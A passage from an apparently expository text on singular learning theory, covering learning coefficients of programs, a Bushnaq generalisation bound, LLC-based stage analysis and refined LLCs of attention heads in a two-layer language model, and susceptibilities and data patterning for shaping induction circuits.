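and they prove that it has the same learning coefficient. A program that answers every input correctly has H = 0, and the gradient there is zero, so it is a critical point.

Their main theorem expresses all the derivatives of H at a correct program in terms of counts of harmful errors. Let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways a single read error of type i, such as reading "accept" for "reject" in a particular entry, makes the answer to input x wrong. The second derivative of H with respect to the probabilities of errors i and j is twice the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over the inputs. Higher derivatives involve combinations of several errors. The Hessian is invertible exactly when no gᵢ is a weighted sum of the others, so that each type of error has a distinct effect.

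Because these counts depend on how the program works, two programs with identical answers can have different learning coefficients. A Bayesian learner with enough data would then prefer one of them.

### Recognising the letter A

One of Murfet and Troiani's example machines decides whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. The task can be worked by hand if every string has one letter and the machine runs for one step. The machine has three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states (reject and accept), and it starts in "reject". It switches to "accept" if it reads A and stays in "reject" if it reads B.

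The table has six rows, one for each pair of symbol and state. In each row the machine can misread the symbol to write in two ways, the new state in one way and the direction in two ways, which gives 30 error probabilities altogether. Only two of them affect the answer. Let u be the probability of misreading the new state in the row for A and "reject", and v the same for B and "reject". If the two letters are equally common,

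H = ½u² + ½v².

So λ = 1, whereas a regular model with 30 parameters would have λ = 15. The other 28 probabilities can take any value, because the machine never uses those entries or uses them only in ways that don't affect the answer. If the data contained only As, v could also take any value, and λ would be 1/2.

Error correction can lower a program's λ. Suppose a program's answer depends on three entries, with error probabilities u, v and w. If any one error spoils the answer, H is close to (u + v + w)², and λ = 3/2. If the program instead takes a majority vote, only two or more errors can spoil the answer, so H is close to (uv + uw + vw)², and λ = 3/4. With 10,000 examples, the voting program has an advantage of about 1,000 to one, ignoring constants. This assumes that the vote itself never goes wrong. Murfet and Troiani likewise have to restrict which errors can occur, since no later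 step can repair an error in the last step.

A program that needs only one entry has an even lower λ, 1/2. So redundancy is an advantage only over programs that depend on just as many entries but don't correct errors. λ measures how much of the code has to be read correctly. It can't be measuring the code's length, because all the tables in this setting have the same size.

The Hessian can be misleading here because it can be degenerate even when λ is not reduced. If two errors have identical effects, H = (u + v)², which has a degenerate Hessian. This expression had λ = 1/2 in the first examples of a learning coefficient because u and v could cancel. Here u and v are probabilities, which can't be negative, so they can't cancel and λ = 1. Murfet and Troiani look for a program's internal structure in such correlations between errors, but at an exact program these correlations do not lower λ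 by themselves.

Murfet and Troiani acknowledge that there is no general definition of a program's internal structure, so the link between structure and geometry also rests on examples rather than a theorem. The geometry depends on the choice of universal machine and on the number of steps. Murfet and Troiani also expect the lower-order terms of the free energy to matter when a learner searches for programs, so comparing two values of λ is only a starting point.

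### A bound that allows the inputs to change

Unused table entries have a counterpart in algorithmic information theory, which studies information in terms of the programs that produce it. Suppose every program is a string of 1,000 bits, but some task needs only 100. The remaining 900 can be anything, so a fraction of about 2^(−100) of all the strings will do the task. A uniform prior over long strings therefore favours short programs. Solomonoff induction, a central idea of the field, is Bayesian learning over all programs. No computer can carry it out in full, but it has strong guarantees that don't require the inputs to come from one fixed distribution.

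Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, carries this kind of guarantee over to neural networks. Choose any setting of the weights w* as a reference, and any tolerance ε. Let C be minus the logarithm, to base 2, of the share of the prior volume in which the network's log-probabilities are within ε of the reference's on every possible input. After N examples, the total expected loss of a Bayesian learner, in bits, is at most

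C + Nε + the total expected loss of w*.

The proof is short. The probability the learner gives the whole sequence of labels is an average over the prior, so it is at least the contribution from the region close to w*. Each setting in that region gives the labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives them, and the region's share of the prior is 2^(−C). Taking minus the logarithm gives the bound.

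The result holds for any number of examples and any sequence of inputs. Bushnaq assumes yes-or-no labels and a uniform prior over a box of weights, but says the proof also works for other priors. The loss doesn't have to be analytic, so Skalse's worry about ReLU networks doesn't apply. But every network in the region used for C has to match the reference on every input that might occur, while the volume that defines λ only requires a small average error on the training distribution. The region for C is therefore usually smaller and takes more bits to specify.

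Suppose a network learns to recognise animals in outdoor photographs and then has to recognise them indoors. Let C be 1,000 bits at a tolerance of 0.01, and let the reference be a perfect predictor. After 10,000 outdoor photographs, the total loss is at most 1,100 bits, or 0.11 bits per photograph. After a further 1,000 indoor photographs, the total is at most 1,110 bits. The bound limits only the total, so in principle all the loss could come from the indoor photographs, at more than one bit each, which is worse than guessing. The average indoor loss is guaranteed to be small only after many more indoor photographs. After 100,000, for example, it is at most 0.021 bits.

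The learner also has to keep updating on the correct indoor labels. The guarantee adds up predictions that each use all the earlier answers, so it doesn't cover a network whose weights stay fixed after training, which is how developers deploy most models. For such a network, the bound explains why a simple solution that works everywhere is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that training on outdoor photographs will find one.

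The bound does not settle the dispute over simplicity, because it also applies to Skalse's polynomial model. In that model, the volumes in the table make C about five bits larger for the constant 1 than for x⁴. For short programs to need few bits in a neural network, the network's prior would have to resemble a uniform prior over programs. Bushnaq expects one direction of this resemblance to hold, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network. The other direction is that a network needs few extra bits to learn whatever a short program can predict. Bushnaq thinks this is false for some architectures, including polynomials.

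Recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps can simulate a general-purpose computer with limited memory and time. Bushnaq at first thought that this would be enough for the proof, which turned out to be harder. Unused entries in a table or a bit string have no effect whatever their values, but it is difficult to arrange a network's computation so that unused weights never interfere with it. Each weight that has to be held near a particular value adds to C. The size of C for trained networks is also unknown. Bushnaq asks whether C grows like a constant times log(1/ε), as the corresponding quantity in singular learning theory does, and whether the sampling method used for the LLC could estimate it.

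## A two-layer language model: how attention heads specialise

In 2021 and 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic analysed small language models that had two layers of attention heads and none of the other layers that transformers usually have. They found induction heads in these models. Nobody knows in advance which algorithm a language model will learn from ordinary text, but for this design researchers knew part of the answer before anyone estimated an LLC.

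### Sixteen attention heads

The model takes in text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token at every position. For each position it keeps a running list of 256 numbers. Each attention head adds information to that list from the tokens it attends to. Each layer has eight heads, and the second layer's heads can use what the first layer added.

Suppose a story mentions the name Dursley, which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, so at "urs" it records that the previous token was "D". When "D" occurs again some paragraphs later, an induction head in the second layer attends to the position with that record, which holds "urs", and raises the probability that "urs" comes next. Together the two heads can continue a name that never occurred in the training data,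 which neither could do alone.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained this design on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text that includes computer code. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, which reports the work, is the retitled final version of the paper whose regression transformer became simpler late in training. The language model has 3.4 million weights, most of which store its vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, and each attention head has about 33,000.

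### Stages in the LLC curve

As in the regression experiment, Hoogland and colleagues divided the training run at the points where the smoothed LLC curve levels off. They computed the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step and placed a boundary where the slope was zero or fell below a small tolerance. The boundaries depend on the measurement spacing, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance, but once these are fixed, the procedure requires no further judgement.

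| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | It learns which token tends to follow which |
| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
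| 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

The boundaries between the second, third and fourth stages are hard to see in the loss. Each time the number of steps doubles, the loss falls by an average of 0.43 in the second stage, 0.47 in the third and 0.40 in the fourth.

To find out what the stages mean, Hoogland and colleagues tracked several measures that don't involve the LLC. They counted how often each token follows another in the training data. The model's predictions come closest to these frequencies at about step 900, when the cross-entropy is only 0.3 above its lowest possible value. Until then, erasing all information about token positions doesn't measurably harm the model, but afterwards it does. During the second stage, the model also improves much more at finishing common sequences such as "L/in/ux" than at predicting ordinary text of the same length.

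For the later stages, the researchers used sequences of random tokens, which show where a head attends when the text has no meaning. Two first-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token during the third and fourth stages. In the fourth stage, two second-layer heads begin to find earlier occurrences of a repeated token. At the same time, the model's predictions at the 500th token of a text improve relative to those at the 50th, as expected if it has learned to use repetition.

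The evidence is strongest for the boundary at step 900, where several measures change together, though the small vocabulary may make this stage more prominent than in a standard model. The boundary between the third and fourth stages is less distinct because the previous-token heads develop on both sides of it. The heads of the induction circuit had begun to read from one another in the second stage, before any visible change in attention or predictions. In a one-layer version of the model, the LLC curve has an extra boundary at about step 400, followed by a fall that Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate.

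The third stage is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because the loss and the LLC both fall. The hypothesis of Bayesian antecedents rules this out if one ignores constants. Both also fell when the list-sorting network's heads divided the work between them, and *measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* likewise reports that the LLC falls as heads specialise.

The fall in the LLC during the third stage may not be robust. Hoogland and colleagues found the first four stages in all five of their training runs, but Wang and colleagues, who trained the same design three more times, report that some runs have no third stage. They also found that the fall flattens out when they measure the LLC on certain other kinds of text, though they suspect this is due to a slight increase in the sampler's nβ rather than the text. The drop of 1.57 may be close to the smallest change the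 estimates can reliably detect.

### The LLC of a single head

An LLC for the whole model can show when something changed but not which part changed. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced the refined LLC in a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

Divide the weights into V, which belongs to the component of interest, and U, which contains all the others. At the trained setting w* = (u*, v*), hold U fixed at u* and let only V vary. Then choose a data distribution q′, which can differ from the training data, and let ℓ′ be the average loss on it. Let vol(t) be the volume of settings v near v* for which ℓ′(u*, v) − ℓ′(u*, v*) is less than t. The refined LLC is

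λ(w*; V, q′) = −lim log₂ [ vol(t/2) / vol(t) ], as t → 0.

If the volume shrinks like t^λ, halving t multiplies it by 2^(−λ), so λ is the same exponent as before, but for fewer weights or different data. The sampler is the same except that it computes losses and gradients on examples from q′ and moves only the weights in V.

The refined LLCs of the parts don't have to add up to the LLC of the whole. With the loss (u + v)², for example, freezing either weight leaves a quadratic in the other, so each weight has a refined LLC of 1/2. The pair also has an LLC of 1/2.

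The point v* is often not a local minimum of ℓ′, which affects how one should read the results. Training on the whole Pile does not minimise the loss on computer code alone, so some slope will usually remain at v*. This slope lowers the estimate, as it does in the middle of training.

The other problem is that the estimates depend on curvature. Wang and colleagues used nβ = 30 and a localisation strength of 200. By the quadratic formula, a direction with curvature 1 then contributes 0.065 to the estimate and one with curvature 2 contributes 0.115, when both should contribute 0.5. Only directions with a curvature above about 7 contribute more than half that amount. So if a head becomes more important to the loss, its estimate will rise even if it hasn't become more complex. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the values but have reason to trust the order of the heads. However, differences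 in curvature can distort the order too.

### Heads with similar jobs have similar curves

Wang and colleagues had to classify the heads without using the LLC before they could compare LLC curves with what the heads do. They ablated one head at a time, replacing its output with its average over the data, and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. They then used a program to match these predictions to templates and checked the matches by hand.

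The first layer has two previous-token heads, a head that attends almost only to the current token, and five multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that may have gaps, such as "neither … nor" or "prevent … from". The second layer has two induction heads and six multigram heads. Some multigram heads have recognisable specialities. One predicts phrases common in news articles, such as "Associated Press", and another handles numbers and prices.

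Wang and colleagues then estimated the refined LLC of every head throughout training and used standard clustering algorithms to group similar curves. In the second layer, all four algorithms separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. Choosing two of the eight heads at random would pick the induction heads one time in 28. The first layer separated less cleanly. When the algorithms divided it into two groups, they put one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads. Unusually, this head was spreading its attention over the spaces between words at step 8,500.

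Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye, because the usual measures of cluster quality were uninformative with only eight curves per layer. The clustering algorithms used curves measured on computer code as well as on the Pile, so the clusters reflect more data than the plots of the Pile curves show.

At the end of training, the second-layer multigram heads that have memorised more patterns tend to have a higher LLC, while the induction heads and the heads that match brackets have low values. This agrees with the idea that the LLC measures how much information a head needs. An induction head needs one rule to copy the continuation of a repeated sequence, whereas a head that completes hundreds of stock phrases has to store each of them. However, the way patterns are counted favours this result, because a bracket head's count is the number of different pairs of opening and closing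 marks, which is bound to be small.

### Computer code separates two induction heads

Code repeats variable names and bits of syntax but contains few of the phrases that multigram heads have learned. Wang and colleagues therefore expected that measuring on code would raise the refined LLC of the induction heads and lower that of the multigram heads specialised in ordinary prose. Both predictions held in the second layer. A leftover slope in the loss lowers the estimates, so it could explain part of the fall but not the rise.

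The two induction heads, which the paper labels 1:6 and 1:7, also differ. The first number is the layer, and both numbers start from zero. Their refined LLCs are almost identical on the Pile at the end of training, but 1:6 has a clearly higher one on code.

This suggested that 1:6 had specialised in the kinds of repetition common in code. To check, Wang and colleagues ablated each head and looked at which predictions worsened most. Those for 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters, though the paper gives examples and no count. The code curves also suggested that 1:7 forms several thousand steps earlier than 1:6. When the researchers ablated either head, the other's contribution to in-context learning appeared at about the time its curve indicated.

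This result is the paper's best evidence that the refined LLC is useful. Existing measures of induction did not distinguish the two heads, but the measurement on code gave a specific reason to look for a difference. Changing the data while measuring the whole model was less informative, because text from Wikipedia, children's stories and scientific abstracts all gave roughly the same curve, shifted up or down. The LLC was higher for mathematics than for computer science, then physics, then economics, an order that did not surprise Wang and colleagues.

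### A circuit for nested brackets

A single attention head can predict a token from the current token and one earlier token. Longer patterns may need both layers. For instance, if a quotation is inside parentheses, the model has to close the quotation mark before the parenthesis, so it must track which marks are still open.

Wang and colleagues suspected that heads would give up some simple patterns when the two layers began to cooperate on longer ones. To test this, they treated a trained one-layer model's predictions as the correct answers and defined the loss as the divergence between these and the two-layer model's predictions on the same text. A head's refined LLC should then reflect what the head stores about patterns simple enough for one layer.

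Early in training, these values were close to the ordinary refined LLCs. From the third stage on, they fell in the first-layer multigram heads but kept rising in the second layer until the fifth stage. The fall was surprising because ablation indicated that the first-layer heads were still mainly involved in multigrams. Wang and colleagues conjectured that these heads were dropping simple patterns and starting to pass information to the second layer.

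The measurement is weak evidence for that conclusion. By the third stage, the two-layer model has begun to make predictions that a one-layer model can't, so its weights are moving away from any minimum of this loss. That alone would lower the estimates. It doesn't explain why the first layer's values fell before the second layer's, but it means the fall may have nothing to do with stored patterns. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024), Hoogland describes this kind of signal as something that can prompt a researcher to investigate. The evidence for the circuit comes from the researchers' follow-up work.

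Repeating the ablations at step 8,500 and at the end of training showed that some patterns had moved between heads. At step 8,500, a first-layer head was responsible for phrases such as "years ago", but by the end a second-layer head had taken them over. Another first-layer head, 0:7, at first completed words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". Later it affected the same bracket patterns as 1:5, the second-layer head that specialises in closing brackets.

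The most direct check was path patching, a way of disabling the connection between two components while leaving the rest of the model intact. Wang and colleagues ran the model on artificial sentences with parentheses:

1. They replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with averages and saved what 1:5 then produced.
2. They ran the model again without any ablation, but substituted the saved output for that of 1:5.

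Any increase in the loss must then come from information that 1:5 did not receive. The loss increased for nested brackets, starting at about the time the first-layer heads seemed to change their role. Brackets without nesting showed an effect in the fourth stage, but it was small by the end of training.

They also compared weight matrices to measure how much a second-layer head uses the directions a first-layer head writes to when computing where to attend. In the fourth stage, this overlap increases between the multigram heads of the two layers and begins to decrease between the first-layer multigram heads and the induction heads.

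Path patching shows that head 1:5 needs the first layer for nested brackets, because it intervenes on the model rather than only measuring a correlation. As far as Wang and colleagues know, this circuit is the first for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language. They also describe a broader "multigram circuit" that involves all the multigram heads. But for the other multigram heads, the evidence is the overlap between matrices and a few patterns that moved from one layer to the other. Hoogland acknowledged to Filan that the team still doesn't fully understand the model.

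### Curvature and ablation as alternatives

Wang and colleagues also tried to get the same information from older methods. The trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvatures in all directions, detects the end of the first stage and the end of the third. It misses the boundary between the second and third, and it keeps rising in the fifth stage while the LLC levels off. For individual heads in the first layer, it distinguishes the previous-token and current-token heads from the rest. In the second layer, going by the trace, one could easily group head 1:6 with the multigram heads. On code, the trace was so noisy that they call the results inconclusive, and they say their method may be at fault. They also tried the rank of the Hessian, but the result depended heavily on the threshold below which a curvature counts as zero.

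Wang and colleagues consider the partial agreement between LLC and trace meaningful because the calculations are so different. The trace uses second derivatives at a single point, while the LLC estimate uses gradients at many points nearby. But the quadratic formula gives a reason to expect agreement. In directions with curvature well below 7, the contribution to the LLC estimate is nearly proportional to the curvature, so the estimate partly measures the trace. The two differ mainly in the steepest directions. The largest curvature reached about 5,000 during training, which adds that amount to the trace but at most 1/2 to the LLC estimate. This could also explain why the LLC curves are easier to read.

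Ablation scores, the increase in loss when one disables a head, take less compute than LLC estimates and work about as well for many purposes. Hoogland and colleagues spent about 200 GPU hours estimating the LLC of the whole model throughout a run that had taken about 6 GPU hours to train, though far fewer sampling chains were enough for further runs. Ablation scores distinguish the previous-token heads, the current-token head and the induction head 1:7. They show more clearly than the LLC that the first-layer head attending to spaces was unusual for most of training, but they separate head 1:6 less clearly.

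One of these comparisons casts doubt on the claim that the LLC measures complexity. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different text, and ranking the heads by final ablation score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by final LLC. Ranking them by Hessian trace gave a similar order. So the heads that have memorised the most patterns are probably also the ones whose ablation most harms the model's performance. Since LLC estimates rise with a head's importance, their correlation with the number of memorised patterns doesn't show that the LLC measures complexity. A better test would compare heads that are equally important but store different numbers of patterns.

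### How much depends on one training run

The three additional runs had broadly similar LLC curves. Each had one current-token head and at least one previous-token head and one induction head. Clusters fitted to the original run mostly gave the right types for heads in the new runs, with a few mistakes in the first layer. The refined LLCs of the multigram heads always began to fall after the second stage, even in runs where the LLC of the whole model did not.

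However, two of the four runs produced only one induction head, so they had no pair to separate with the code measurement. The comparison of runs covers the curves and the types of head but not the bracket experiment. All the runs also use the same small architecture.

The link between the LLC and the heads' functions has the most support here of any in the four-part correspondence, because the clusters largely reappear in new runs. But the curves only showed that some heads differ from others, and finding out what each head does required ablation.

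There is less evidence that geometry drives the order of learning. Hoogland and colleagues found that the LLC and the model change at the same time, but they leave establishing a causal connection to future work. Staged specialisation can also be explained without the learning coefficient. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analyse a simplified model of attention trained with SGD. Its heads are unspecialised at first, then align one after another with hidden directions in the data. The model is meant to capture what researchers see in real transformers, including the many heads that stay redundant.

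The evidence that training data shapes structure is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues suggest that code in the training data may have shaped head 1:6, but they varied only the data used to measure the trained model and its earlier checkpoints, not the data used to train it. The direct test would be to retrain the model with less code and see whether such a head still forms. A later method uses quantities called susceptibilities to estimate how a model would respond to a small change in the data, without retraining it.

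## Changing the data to change the structure

Physicists often study the inside of a material by disturbing it slightly and measuring how it responds. Since 2025, researchers at Timaeus have adapted this method to neural networks. They change the data distribution slightly and measure the response of each attention head or other component. They can also run the calculation in reverse to work out which data should produce a structure they want. They can then test whether the structure appears by training a new network on those data.

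### A wall inside a magnet

*Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) explains the method with the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. Each site of a square grid has a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1), and the energy is lower when neighbouring spins agree. The probability of an arrangement of spins is proportional to exp(−β · energy), where β is the inverse temperature. When β is small, the spins are nearly random. Once β exceeds about 0.44, most of them line up.

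Elliott and Murfet take a 20 × 20 grid and remove all but one of the spins in a column down the middle, which leaves a wall with a small gap. If a weak magnetic field is applied to one spin in the left half, its neighbours tend to follow it, and their neighbours follow them, but little of this influence gets past the wall. We can therefore tell from the responses of the two halves which side the spin is on.

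We can estimate the response from the magnet's random fluctuations without applying the field, because the response of a region's total spin is β times its covariance with the chosen spin in the undisturbed magnet. Elliott and Murfet estimated these covariances from 20,000 simulated arrangements at each temperature. With β around 0.35, the chosen spin's covariance with its own half was more than 25 times its covariance with the other half.

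In a second grid, a wall divides only the right half, leaving an open region A on the left and regions B and C above and below the wall. They chose two spins in each region and calculated each one's covariance with all three regions. Every spin had its largest covariance, between about 25 and 41, with its own region. Spins in B had covariances of 11 to 16 with A, but at most about 1 with C. The upper spin in A had a covariance of 15 with B and 3 with C, and the lower one had 4 with B and 13 with C. Someone who saw only these 18 numbers could work out that B and C are separate, that both border A, and roughly where A's two spins lie within it.

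In the first grid, the wall is detectable only at some temperatures. When β is below 0.2, both covariances are small. Near β = 0.44, the spins influence each other over such long distances that the gap is enough to connect the halves, and the ratio falls towards 1. Measurements on networks depend on the sampler's nβ for the same reason.

### From spins to weights

In a network, the weights take the place of the spins, the loss takes the place of the energy, and a change in the data takes the place of the field. Mix a small share h of new data into the training distribution. If L is the loss on the old data and L′ the loss on the new, the loss on the mixture is L + hΔL, where ΔL = L′ − L. Let f be any quantity that depends on the weights. With the prior φ, its average over the tempered posterior is

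⟨f⟩_h = ∫ f · exp(−nβ(L + hΔL)) φ dw / ∫ exp(−nβ(L + hΔL)) φ dw.

Differentiate this with respect to h and set h to zero. The numerator contributes −nβ⟨fΔL⟩ and the denominator contributes +nβ⟨f⟩⟨ΔL⟩, where the averages are now over the original posterior. Together they make −nβ times the covariance of f and ΔL. The susceptibility χ is this derivative divided by nβ, so

χ = −Cov(f, ΔL).

To study a component, researchers let f be the excess loss when only that component's weights vary and all other weights keep their trained values. The new data can be a single token in one context. The susceptibility to a data set is the average of the susceptibilities to its tokens, so the single-token values are enough to calculate the response to any mixture.

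Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its loss is u² on half the examples and v² on the other half. The average loss is (u² + v²)/2, an ordinary bowl. Let f be u²/2, the part of this loss that comes from u. Its posterior average is 1/(2nβ). If the share of the first kind of example rises from 1/2 to (1 + h)/2, the bowl gets steeper in the u direction, and the average of f falls to 1/(2nβ(1 + h)). The susceptibility of u is therefore −1/(2n²β²) for the first kind of example and +1/(2n²β²) for the second. The signs are reversed for v, so we can use them to tell which weight affects the loss on which examples.

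Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure for network components in *Structural Inference* and described it as a kind of "rate of change" of the LLC. The description is only approximate. In the two-weight model, the LLC of u is 1/2 for every mixture, yet the susceptibility of u isn't zero. Changing the data alters both the posterior and the loss averaged over it, but the susceptibility includes only the effect of the change in the posterior. In this model the two effects cancel exactly, so the LLC stays constant.

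To estimate the susceptibilities, researchers run one SGLD chain that moves only the component's weights and another that moves all the weights. At each draw, they record the overall loss and the loss on every token of interest. Holding the other weights fixed introduces an unknown constant for each component, so they rescale the values to give every component the same spread. This removes the constant but also hides which components respond most strongly. Elliott and Murfet prove that the estimates become correct as nβ goes to infinity and β goes to zero, but the experiments on language models use nβ between 3 and 30.

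The loss kernel, which Adam, Furman and Hoogland introduced in 2025, is a related measure that doesn't involve components. It is the covariance between the losses on two examples under the same kind of random changes to the weights. Its value is high if changes that raise the loss on one example also tend to raise the loss on the other. In the two-weight model, the kernel is positive for two examples of the same kind and zero for examples of different kinds. Calculating it takes a single chain, but it shows only which examples the network treats alike, not which part of the network is responsible.

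### Recovering a known circuit

Baker and colleagues tested susceptibilities on the two-layer language model with 16 attention heads whose functions Wang and colleagues had already worked out. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their data sets, which included code, patents, court opinions and emails, and estimated every head's susceptibility to every token. They interpret a negative value as meaning that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value as meaning that it works against the prediction.

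They then applied principal component analysis to the responses, separately for each layer. To interpret each direction, they looked at the most extreme tokens and counted how many fitted each of six patterns: word starts, word parts, word ends, spaces, closing brackets, and induction patterns. An induction pattern is an uncommon pair of tokens that has occurred earlier in the text.

| Direction | Share of variance, first and second layer | Main contrast between tokens | Heads |
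|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% and 99.1% | Word ends, induction patterns and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | All respond alike |
| 2 | 1.8% and 0.4% | Word ends against induction patterns | The induction circuit against all other heads |
| 3 | 0.7% and 0.1% | Closing brackets against other tokens | Three known bracket heads and two others |

The second direction is the main result. It separates the two induction heads, the two previous-token heads and the current-token head from all the remaining heads. Some division was inevitable, because the second direction must be orthogonal to the first, in which all heads respond alike. But there are 127 ways to split eight heads into two groups, and the analysis found the right one in both layers, in all four training runs. The third direction matches the known bracket heads less well.

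Susceptibilities also depend on a token's role in its context. For one first-layer head, the token "to" has positive susceptibilities when it is an ordinary word and negative ones when it is part of a typesetting command. For one induction head, the sign also differs between a slash in a web address and a slash between alternatives, as in "either/or".

To check their estimates, Baker and colleagues compared the susceptibility to each whole data set with the average over its tokens. The correlation was 0.96, and the slope was 9.8, close to the 10 that the theory predicts for their settings. They also compared susceptibilities with ablation, token by token, for two heads on two data sets, and found almost no correlation. They take this to mean that susceptibilities provide new information. On their reading of the sign, a head with a negative susceptibility to a token should help predict that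 token, so ablating the head should make the prediction worse. The lack of correlation means that ablation, the usual test of what a head contributes, does not confirm this reading.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), by Wang, Baker and colleagues, follows the same model through training. The average response to each pattern starts small and grows as the model develops. When the induction circuit forms, the responses spread out along the second direction, and only the tokens in induction patterns move. The researchers plotted the responses with UMAP, a method for showing high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions. In these plots, tokens that follow long runs of spaces form a separate "fin", ordered by the length of the run. The researchers had no previously identified circuit to check this pattern against.

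### Hundreds of clusters in a larger model

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) then studied Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model from a family of open language models trained on the Pile. They estimated the responses of 32 components to 780,000 tokens in context. They then linked each token to the 45 with the most similar responses and searched for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to other tokens.

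This search found 510 clusters. Some contain a single token in a single role, such as the 2 in "squared". Others contain different tokens with the same role, such as letters used as variables after a multiplication sign. Opening and closing quotation marks are in separate clusters, as are the brackets in "f(x)" and those in a list of options "(a), (b)". A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the labels, and the researchers reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted over 90 per cent of their tokens.

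Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by splitting the probabilities of text into patterns, much as a matrix splits into singular values. Suppose some sentences always continue with a capital letter, some always with a new line, and some with either. One pattern is the average of the two continuations, and another is the contrast between them, which doesn't involve the third kind of sentence. They prove that a token's vector of susceptibilities is a weighted sum of the model's responses to such patterns, minus a constant. The weights depend only on the text, so tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities. But finding the patterns of real text would require the true probability of every continuation, so nobody can check whether these patterns produce the clusters.

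Because there was no complete map of Pythia-14M's heads to compare with, Gordon and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal signals into many parts, only a few of them active at once. For 259 of the 510 clusters, they found a feature that was unusually active on at least 80 per cent of the cluster's tokens, and almost all of these features were active on less than 5 per cent of tokens from other clusters. The features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M. Some of the agreement may be trivial, since a cluster of one token will match any feature that detects that token. The clusters also held together in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, although a new search in those models found only 241 to 358 clusters.

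The most informative control replaces the posterior with plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights, so the loss no longer affects which weights the sampler visits. If the geometry of the loss matters, this should make the results worse. With the noise, the search found 288 clusters instead of 510. The clusters averaged 567 tokens instead of 976 and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks.

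So the loss landscape improves the results, but sampling without it still produces more than half as many clusters. The settings also limit what we can learn from the control about singularities. With nβ = 3 and a localisation strength of 300, the pull towards the trained weights outweighs the loss in every direction with a curvature below 100. Singular learning theory is about the flat directions, but by the quadratic formula for the sampler, the posterior therefore differs from plain noise mainly in the steepest ones.

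### Running the calculation in reverse

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use susceptibilities to choose training data. Arrange them in a matrix X, with a row for each component and a column for each example. If dq is a small change in how often each example occurs, the resulting change in the posterior averages is

dμ = nβ · X · dq.

To get a desired change dμ, one solves this equation for dq. The equation usually has no unique solution, and sometimes has none, so Wang and Murfet use the pseudoinverse of X, which gives the smallest of the data changes that come closest to producing the target. They call the method patterning.

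In the two-weight model, X is proportional to a matrix with rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). If the aim is to constrain u more tightly and v more loosely, the pseudoinverse gives a data change with more examples of the first kind and fewer of the second. It gives no change if the aim is to constrain both weights more tightly, because no mixture of these examples can do that.

Elliott and Murfet point out that the pseudoinverse divides by the singular values of X, so it greatly magnifies sampling errors in the directions where the model hardly responds. They suggest adding a small constant that damps these directions, which makes the solution more stable but slightly biased.

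### Speeding up and delaying the induction circuit

The first experiment again uses the two-layer language model. The second direction in its responses pairs induction patterns in the text with the induction circuit. According to the pseudoinverse, changing the weight of the tokens at one end of that direction should therefore strengthen or weaken the circuit.

Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and left the loss on tokens at the other end unchanged, with a gradual transition in between. They trained four models with each multiplier. Because susceptibilities take a lot of computation, they calculated them for only enough text for about 4,000 steps and repeated this text for about 20,000 steps. The models with a multiplier of 1 were trained on the same repeated text, so they served as a control.

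With a multiplier of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With a multiplier of 2 or 4, they formed earlier than in the control and attended more strongly to the token that had followed the current token's previous occurrence. The control models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three. The second direction accounted for 0.98 per cent of the variance in the first model with a multiplier of 0, compared with 2.96 per cent in the first control model. But this share didn't increase with amplification, and was only 2.16 per cent with a multiplier of 4.

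This is stronger evidence than the comparisons of curves and clusters. Wang and colleagues could only suggest that code in the training data had shaped one of the induction heads. Here the researchers changed the weights of the tokens and kept the architecture and the text the same, so the new weights must have caused the difference in the heads. They also measured the heads by their attention, a measure that doesn't depend on the theory.

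But the experiment doesn't show that susceptibilities are necessary for this effect. Induction heads are useful only where text repeats, so removing most of the reward for predicting repeated text should stop them from forming. A program could find such tokens directly, using Baker and colleagues' definition. Wang and Murfet did not compare their selection with this or any other simpler rule. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

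In two other successful experiments in the same paper, Wang and Murfet chose how to change the data by looking at the UMAP pictures instead of using the matrix. Shortening every run of spaces in the training text to a single space broke up the fin of space tokens. Replacing half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 created a new fin for brackets.

The reweighting had side effects. A multiplier of 0 also changed the responses to word parts, word ends, numbers and opening brackets, and every multiplier other than 1 raised the loss on the original text.

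### Two ways to check brackets

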